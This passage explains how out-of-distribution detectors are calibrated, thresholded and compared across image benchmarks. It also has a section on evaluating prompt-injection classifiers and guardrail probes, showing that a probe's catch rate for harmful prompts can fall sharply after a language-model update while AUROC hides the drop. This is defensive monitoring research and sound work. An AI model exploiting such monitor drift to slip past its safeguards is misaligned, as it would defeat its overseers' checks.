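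Conformal calibration doesn't guarantee any catch rate, because it uses no OOD inputs. It also fails if the calibration images differ systematically from later ID inputs. For example, images from one hospital may not represent those from another. The detector's own training images are unsuitable because their embeddings tend to lie unusually close to the stored ones. With the neighbour distance, each training image would be its own closest neighbour.

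### Verdicts that depend on the reference set

Calibration inputs determine the threshold, but many detectors also need reference inputs to compute the score, such as the training images used to calculate a class average. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured how much a score would change with a different sample of reference images. They kept the test image and the network fixed and recomputed the score 200 times, each time redrawing the reference images of each class at random with replacement. They call the standard deviation of these scores the verdict instability, *T*.

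Their detector uses the distance to the closest class average, plus a penalty for embeddings unusually close to the average of all classes. When the penalty is inactive, the instability is approximately

$$T(x) \approx \frac{\sigma_u}{\sqrt{n_c}}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of reference images in the closest class, and $\sigma_u$ measures how widely that class spreads in the direction of the new image. The full formula, including the penalty, explained 82% to 97% of the variance in instability on four image collections.

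The number of reference images matters most when some classes are rare. In DermaMNIST, a collection of skin lesion images, the classes had between 80 and 4,693 reference images. When Lee and Kang replaced each class's count with the average count, the share of variance explained fell from 92% to 28%.

For a score *s* and a fixed threshold *t*, they estimate the chance that a new reference set would reverse the decision as

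$$\Phi\left(-\frac{|s-t|}{T(x)}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. If a lesion scores 0.1 from the threshold and $\sigma_u$ is 1, the chance is about 19% when the closest class has 80 reference images and practically zero when it has 4,693. A detector could thus have stable verdicts for common diseases and unstable ones for rare diseases, which its overall AUROC would not reveal.

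Lee and Kang found that abstaining on the most unfamiliar inputs often leaves verdicts that are less stable, on average, than those left by abstaining at random. They removed up to half of the inputs in order of each score and measured the average instability of the rest. With the Mahalanobis distance, instability was 3% to 13% higher than after random removal, depending on the collection. With the energy score, it was 2% to 3% higher on two collections but 14% lower on DermaMNIST.

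This happens because far-OOD inputs tend to lie in directions along which the closest class varies little. Their scores are high but barely change with the reference set, so removing them leaves the less stable verdicts behind. This isn't evidence that the Mahalanobis distance is bad at detecting OOD inputs, because a verdict's stability doesn't establish whether it is correct. The study measured the instability of only one simple distance detector and did not resample each standard score separately. The result is still a good reason to repeat a close comparison with several reference sets, especially if some classes are small.

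### Tuned and default thresholds

Comparisons between published systems often mix tuned thresholds with default ones. Shire and Kim (2026) faced this problem in *PIDS-Bench* when they tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text written to override an AI system's instructions. These detectors are ordinary classifiers trained on examples of attacks, not OOD detectors, but the same problem arises with both.

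Shire and Kim trained three detectors themselves and chose the thresholds that gave the highest F1 on validation data. F1 here balances false alarms against missed attacks. They left external detectors at their default settings, a threshold of 0.5 for those that output a probability. They compare F1, catch rates and false-alarm rates only within each group, because a difference between groups may come from the thresholds alone.

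The tuned thresholds show how arbitrary a default of 0.5 can be. Shire and Kim trained each model five times with different random seeds. The best threshold for a fine-tuned DeBERTa language model ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across runs, although its F1 on ordinary test data hardly changed. Using one run's threshold for another could produce a very different false-alarm rate on difficult inputs.

But changing the threshold cannot fix every detector. No threshold gave any of the three trained detectors both an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test and a false-alarm rate of 10% or less on harmless prompts about security topics. With F1 kept at or above 0.95, their lowest false-alarm rates averaged 23% to 28%. Testing the whole range of thresholds therefore helps to show whether the threshold is badly placed or the detector cannot separate the two groups well enough.

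### When the model changes and the threshold does not

A carefully chosen threshold can stop working when engineers update the underlying network. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies probes, small linear classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and flag harmful prompts. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then updated the language model without changing the probes or thresholds.

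The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 combinations of update and dataset tested, and fell by more than half in one. The largest increase came from replacing the original Mistral-7B model with its instruction-following version. AUROC never changed by more than 0.6 percentage points. The table gives percentages.

| Model and threshold | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
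|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, original threshold | 1.0 | 39.6 | 91.7 |
| New model, original threshold | 15.1 | 79.1 | 91.1 |
| New model, new threshold | 1.0 | 35.1 | 91.1 |

With the original threshold, the probe's catch rate for harmful prompts seems to double after the model update. At the same false-alarm rate, though, the probe catches slightly fewer harmful prompts on the new model than on the old one.

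If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order of the scores doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same, but more benign prompts exceed the threshold. If benign scores follow a bell curve, an increase of 1.3 standard deviations raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%. A drop in scores is less visible to users and may be more dangerous. After an update from one instruction-following version of Mistral-7B to the next, the share of harmful prompts flagged fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.4 points.

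Strict thresholds are more fragile. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 combinations when the target was 1%, but in only five when it was 5%. A bell curve shows why, since a rise of half a standard deviation more than triples a 1% rate, to 3.4%, but multiplies a 5% rate by about two and a half, to 12.6%.

The repair requires no new labels if engineers have kept the benign prompts from calibration. They run these prompts through the new model and reset the threshold. In nine combinations where Shire and Kim tested this, the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98% and 1.02%. The repair may not restore the catch rate, so engineers also need to test the updated system on labelled harmful prompts.

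Engineers can also use the stored prompts to check whether an update has substantially changed the false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim estimated the new rate from the mean and standard deviation of the prompts' scores. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and network layer, this check flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 90% of the others. A rule based on a large drop in AUROC, or a low AUROC after the update, flagged only 2% of the cases in which the rate had changed that much.

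## Whether a benchmark ranking holds in a new deployment

Detectors may rank differently on different datasets, so even a fair benchmark can mislead an engineer whose data differ from the benchmark's.

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested whether detector rankings hold across datasets of small images. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers and paired them with seven OOD datasets, which gave 16 pairs without shared classes. The Mahalanobis distance beat the maximum softmax probability on 14 pairs and beat ODIN on 12, but no detector beat another on all 16. Zhang and colleagues later found no single best detector on larger benchmarks either.

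The amount of training data also mattered. With a tenth of the ID training images, the Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on only three pairs and the softmax score on seven. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few examples. For an embedding with 512 features, the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set is only 5,000 images.

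They also built two artificial datasets to show that neither kind of score is better in principle. In the first, the OOD points lie far from all the training data and far from the boundary between the two classes. A linear classifier is more confident about them than about ID points, so the softmax score has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100%. In the second, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, near a few stray ID points. The softmax score then has an AUROC of 100%, and the distance has one of 32.5%.

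### Seventeen kinds of familiar data

De la Jara and colleagues ran a much broader audit in July 2026, covering 17 ID datasets and seven detectors. They used CLIP as a classifier without training it for each task. In place of logits, they used CLIP's similarities between an image and texts such as "a photo of a dog". The detectors included MCM, a softmax score with a high temperature; GL-MCM, which adds the same kind of evidence from small patches of the image; and NegLabel, which uses extra words, as described below.

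For seven of the datasets, the table gives the percentage of OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. The last two rows leave out a set of textures that overlapped with its own OOD images.

| ID data | Softmax | Maximum logit | Energy | MCM | GL-MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 68 | 75 | 97 | 61 | 51 | 96 | 47 |
| Bird species | 77 | 2 | 21 | 23 | 47 | 2 | 2 |
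| Satellite images | 98 | 61 | 22 | 98 | 88 | 0 | 38 |
| Line drawings | 97 | 40 | 16 | 97 | 96 | 0 | 45 |
| Paintings | 89 | 99 | 99 | 90 | 83 | 90 | 50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87 | 65 | 78 | 83 | 68 | 39 | 89 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 35 | 24 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 70 |
| Mean of 16 datasets | 63.7 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 34.9 | 36.5 |
| Worst of 16 datasets | 98 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 96 | 89 |

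Every detector accepts more than 80% of OOD images on at least one dataset. The Mahalanobis distance has the best average and is the best detector for satellite images, but it is almost useless on ImageNet-1K. An engineer who tested only on ImageNet-1K would have rejected it.

Some of the worst results may partly reflect how the test images were chosen. For 12 of the 17 datasets, the OOD images came from a shared pool of photographs assembled for ImageNet, and the researchers did not remove every picture of a known class. A detector for paintings of animals could therefore lose points for accepting a photograph of one of those animals. On the five datasets with their own OOD sets (two versions of ImageNet, two of CIFAR, and MNIST), five of the seven detectors still have a worst result above 80%. The worst result is 75% for the maximum logit and 68% for GL-MCM.

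De la Jara and colleagues then repeated the comparison with two other vision-language models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core, using the five detectors that need only the image and the class names. They grouped the ID data into 13 units, and the best detector changed with the model in seven of them.

Many of these changes make little difference. If an engineer kept CLIP's best detector for each unit after switching to either of the other models, the share of OOD images accepted would be about 2.5 points higher on average than with the new best detector. The largest increase would be 20 points, on a set of everyday objects. In this audit, changing the data had a larger effect than changing the model. With the same model, using ImageNet-1K's best detector on the other 12 units would accept about 13 points more OOD images on average than using each unit's own best detector, mostly because of the birds and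 satellite images.

### Why the order changes

De la Jara and colleagues propose an explanation that uses the two quantities from the first section, level (the largest logit) and sharpness (the largest logit minus the average logit). A softmax score contains no information about level, because a constant added to every logit cancels out, as we saw with the dog and the aeroplane.

For MCM we can go further and show that the score is almost exactly sharpness. Since a constant makes no difference, we can subtract the average logit $\bar z$ from every logit. MCM then divides by a temperature *T* that is large compared with the remaining differences, so each exponential is close to $1 + (z_c - \bar z)/T$. The differences from the average add up to zero, so the *K* exponentials add up to about *K*, and the largest probability is

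$$\max_c p_c \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max}-\bar z}{T}\right)$$

Suppose an image has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 to three class names. With *T* = 1, the exact softmax and this formula both give a top probability of 36.7%.

Energy behaves differently on CLIP than on an ordinary classifier, where the largest logit dominates the sum of exponentials. CLIP's similarities differ by only a few tenths, so negative energy is close to log *K* plus the average similarity, where *K* is the number of class names. With a thousand class names, a strong match to one of them barely changes that average, which helps explain why energy fails on ImageNet.

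A photograph from ImageNet usually matches one class name much better than the rest, so sharpness is useful and MCM beats the maximum logit. A photograph of a bird may match dozens of similar species almost equally well, which lowers its sharpness. But it still matches them better than a photograph of a chair does, so level separates the bird images from the others almost perfectly. Satellite images don't match any one of their class names much better than the rest. In a larger run on all the images, MCM's AUROC on the satellite images was 20%, so it usually scored the OOD images as more familiar than those.

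The number of classes also affects how detectors compare. When De la Jara and colleagues tested MCM and the maximum logit on subsets of the ImageNet classes, the maximum logit fell further behind as the number of classes grew. An engineer who adds classes to a system may therefore need a different detector, even if the kind of photograph stays the same.

### Words for what an image is not

NegLabel relies on a third kind of evidence, its list of words unlike the class names. It takes about 10,000 of these negative labels from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. With the cat-and-dog classifier, NegLabel would score a picture of a teapot as unfamiliar if the picture matched "kettle" much better than "cat" or "dog".

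Compared with MCM, using words chosen from WordNet reduced the share of OOD images accepted by 13.1 percentage points on ImageNet but increased it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points on MNIST. The procedure for choosing the words hardly adapted to the data, since 89.5% to 93% of the words it chose for other datasets were also on the ImageNet list. WordNet has many names for the objects in ordinary photographs, but these names are little help in telling a handwritten digit from a handwritten letter.

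MNIST is an extreme case because CLIP labels only 38% of its digits correctly. An engineer would probably not use that classifier, with or without a detector. The failure on CIFAR-100, which contains ordinary objects, therefore matters more in practice.

### A guard that combines the evidence

De la Jara and colleagues' remedy, the Complementary Evidence Guard, adds level and sharpness to any detector's score. It converts all three values into percentiles among 1,000 unlabelled ID images, where a low percentile means an unusual value. It then keeps the lowest percentile. An image at the 60th percentile for the original score, the 2nd for level and the 70th for sharpness gets a 2. An average would give it 44, so the weak match would go unnoticed.

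Taking the minimum of the three percentiles gives an ID image three chances to look unusual. If the percentiles were independent, a cutoff at the 5th percentile would reject 14% of ID images, and keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% would require a cutoff near the 1.7th percentile. The guard therefore sets its final threshold on a separate group of ID images.

The table shows the percentage of OOD images accepted, with equal weight for ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST.

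| Detector | Alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 68.0 | 32.1 |
| NegLabel | 56.4 | 29.2 |
| MCM | 42.6 | 30.5 |
| Maximum logit | 40.2 | 30.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 40.0 | 21.7 |
| GL-MCM | 38.1 | 28.8 |

With the guard, the choice of detector matters much less, and the gain does not come just from adding more scores. Replacing level and sharpness with random noise worsened MCM's result from 42.6% to 54.1%. Adding level alone improved it to 32.0%, and adding sharpness alone improved it to 37.5%, as the explanation predicts for a score that ignores level.

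The researchers developed the guard on smaller samples of these five tasks, so the tasks are not a fully independent test. The guard worsened 55 of 135 results (nine versions of the three models, each tested with three detectors on five tasks), one of them by 16 points. A milder version, which gives the original score two thirds of the weight, worsened 14 results, none by more than about one point. But its average gain was 1.5 points instead of 5.7, and the researchers chose that weight after seeing where the first version failed.

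The guard also does not solve the hardest cases. On a collection of drawings, paintings and other styles, MCM accepted 90% of OOD images without the guard and 85% with it. Taking the minimum of the three measures cannot detect an OOD image that looks ordinary on all of them.

### Medical and industrial images

Benchmarks outside ordinary photography show that the problem also occurs beyond vision-language models. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 post-hoc methods on three medical benchmarks built from 14 datasets. The classifiers identified dividing cells in tissue slides, instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Near-OOD inputs included images of other cancers, instruments from other operations, and brains with strokes or tumours.

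The table gives near-OOD AUROC in percent. The ImageNet column repeats Zhang and colleagues' results for comparison.

| Score | ImageNet-1K | Tissue slides | Surgical instruments | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.2 | 56.0 | 40.2 | 76.5 |
| Maximum logit | 76.5 | 56.6 | 40.2 | 49.5 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0 | 55.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 56.9 | 40.2 | 49.4 |
| *k*-nearest-neighbour distance | 71.1 | 61.6 | 55.4 | 97.7 |
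| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4 | 63.2 | 76.5 | 96.2 |

The Mahalanobis distance ranks last of the six scores on ImageNet but first or second on each medical benchmark. Several scores do worse than chance on surgical instruments. The classifier tended to label unfamiliar instruments "grasper". It did so with an average probability of 94% for images from robotic surgery, compared with 79% for graspers in its own ID data. A score that treats high confidence as a sign of familiarity therefore ranks many of these unfamiliar images as more familiar than ID images.

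Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that embedding scores do well because medical images vary less and the classifiers have fewer classes, which may produce more compact groups of embeddings. They present this as a hypothesis for further research.

The Mahalanobis distance combined over several layers was the best method overall, with an average near-OOD AUROC of 96.1%. Its weights came from OOD validation images, which gave it the kind of advantage Lee and Kang measured. It also seemed to respond mainly to changes in the equipment. It separated one tissue dataset almost perfectly when the species, cell type and scanner all differed, but did much worse when only the cell type differed. This might suit a hospital that wants warnings about new scanners, but it would be much less useful for detecting new diseases.

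Industrial images also favour scores that use the embedding or earlier layers. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed nuts, grains, waste and other small objects in a sorting machine. GRAM's AUROC averaged 95.5% over four tasks and four kinds of OOD input, compared with 81.1% for the softmax score and 75.2% for energy. They add that a food sorter can rarely discard 5% of good items. Reducing that loss to 1% raised the share of near-OOD objects that GRAM accepted from 36% to 55%. Even the right detector can therefore perform worse than its published result if the deployment needs a lower false-alarm rate.

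On materials, as described earlier, *MOOD* found every ordinary detector close to chance, so there was no useful ranking to transfer.

### Publishing results for each domain

One response is to publish each detector's result on every dataset, along with its worst result. De la Jara and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case because an average can hide a complete failure. In their table, though, the worst results all lie between 89% and 100%, which shows that every detector can fail badly but gives little basis for choosing one. Worst-case rankings also depend on which datasets the researchers included, since adding one very difficult dataset could change the order.

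The separate results are more useful to an engineer who can find a similar dataset among them. *MetaOOD* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) automates this search. A language model turns short descriptions of datasets and detectors into embeddings, and a second model, trained on past results, predicts which of 11 detectors will do best. On 24 pairs of ID and OOD data, it had a better average rank than 11 other selection methods. It needs no labelled images from the new task, but it uses descriptions of both the training and the test data. Its predictions are probably less reliable when the engineer cannot describe the likely OOD inputs or when no past dataset resembles the new one.

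### Testing on local data

The other response is to test several detectors on examples from the deployment itself. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) shows how much can be learned from a small sample. MCM on CLIP had an AUROC of 97.7% when the ID data were ordinary photographs and the OOD data were plants and animals. On slides of bowel tissue, MCM's AUROC fell to 31.2%, while the Mahalanobis distance reached 79.6%.

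Their system measures each detector's AUROC *A* on labelled local images and gives it the weight

$$w = \max(0,\; 2A - 1)$$

A detector at 80% gets a weight of 0.6, and one at or below 50% gets none. On the tissue slides, combining all nine detectors with equal weights gave an AUROC of 68.6%, and these weights raised it to 78.7%. The full system also uses language models to choose which detectors to run on each image, but choosing at random with the same weights worked just as well (76.6% against 76.3%), so the benefit came from measuring the detectors locally.

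Fifty labelled images were enough to exclude the four detectors that did worse than chance, but would not be enough to choose between two good ones. With 25 ID and 25 OOD images, an AUROC near 75% has a standard error of about 7 points, so a test this small can distinguish 80% from 30% but not from 77%.

Some of the local images must also be OOD, which is a harder requirement to meet. Wisell and Sekeh took theirs from the same three tissue types that supplied the OOD test images, so the result does not show how well the weights would work for a fourth type. An engineer without OOD examples can still set the threshold and measure false alarms on local ID images. To estimate the catch rate, the engineer could leave out one known class at a time, retrain the classifier and measure how often each detector catches images from the missing class. This takes more computing, and the missing classes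 may be easier or harder to detect than the OOD inputs that appear in deployment.

### The case for a standard benchmark

If every team tested only on its own data, nobody could tell whether a new method was better or its test was easier. Tajwar and colleagues complain that earlier researchers each claimed the best results on datasets they had chosen themselves. A shared benchmark makes this selection harder, and researchers need to find the faults in its test images only once.

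Rankings sometimes hold across some of the changes an engineer cares about. On the difficult OOD images of *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, a score from the Mahalanobis family was the best of 21 detectors, or within 2.3 points of the best, for every network tested. This helps an engineer who plans to change the network but keep similar photographs, though no detector did well on the difficult images.

A method may also transfer if researchers design it for several domains. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) presents a method that joins features from several layers into one embedding. Its score multiplies a Mahalanobis distance along the main directions of the training data by the size of the part of the embedding outside those directions. With the same settings in every domain, the method averaged an AUROC of 90.4% on natural images,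 94.9% on medical images and 96.6% on industrial images. Energy averaged 70.1%, 55.1% and 67.3% on the same domains. The multi-layer Mahalanobis method that had led on medical images reached 98.4% on them in this study, but only 54.4% on ImageNet.

This is good evidence against the idea that every detector must fail somewhere, but the researchers knew all three domains when they published the method, so a fourth would be a stronger test. Of the two parts of the score, the distance alone did better on natural images (89.9% against 76.4% for the remainder), while the remainder did better on medical images (95.7% against 91.4%).

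A standard benchmark is most useful for deciding which methods to test locally, especially if it covers several domains. An engineer should choose candidates that use different kinds of evidence, such as one logit score and one embedding score, because two similar scores are likely to fail on the same data. If no local OOD examples exist, a detector with steady results across many domains is a safer choice than the one that ranks first on ImageNet.
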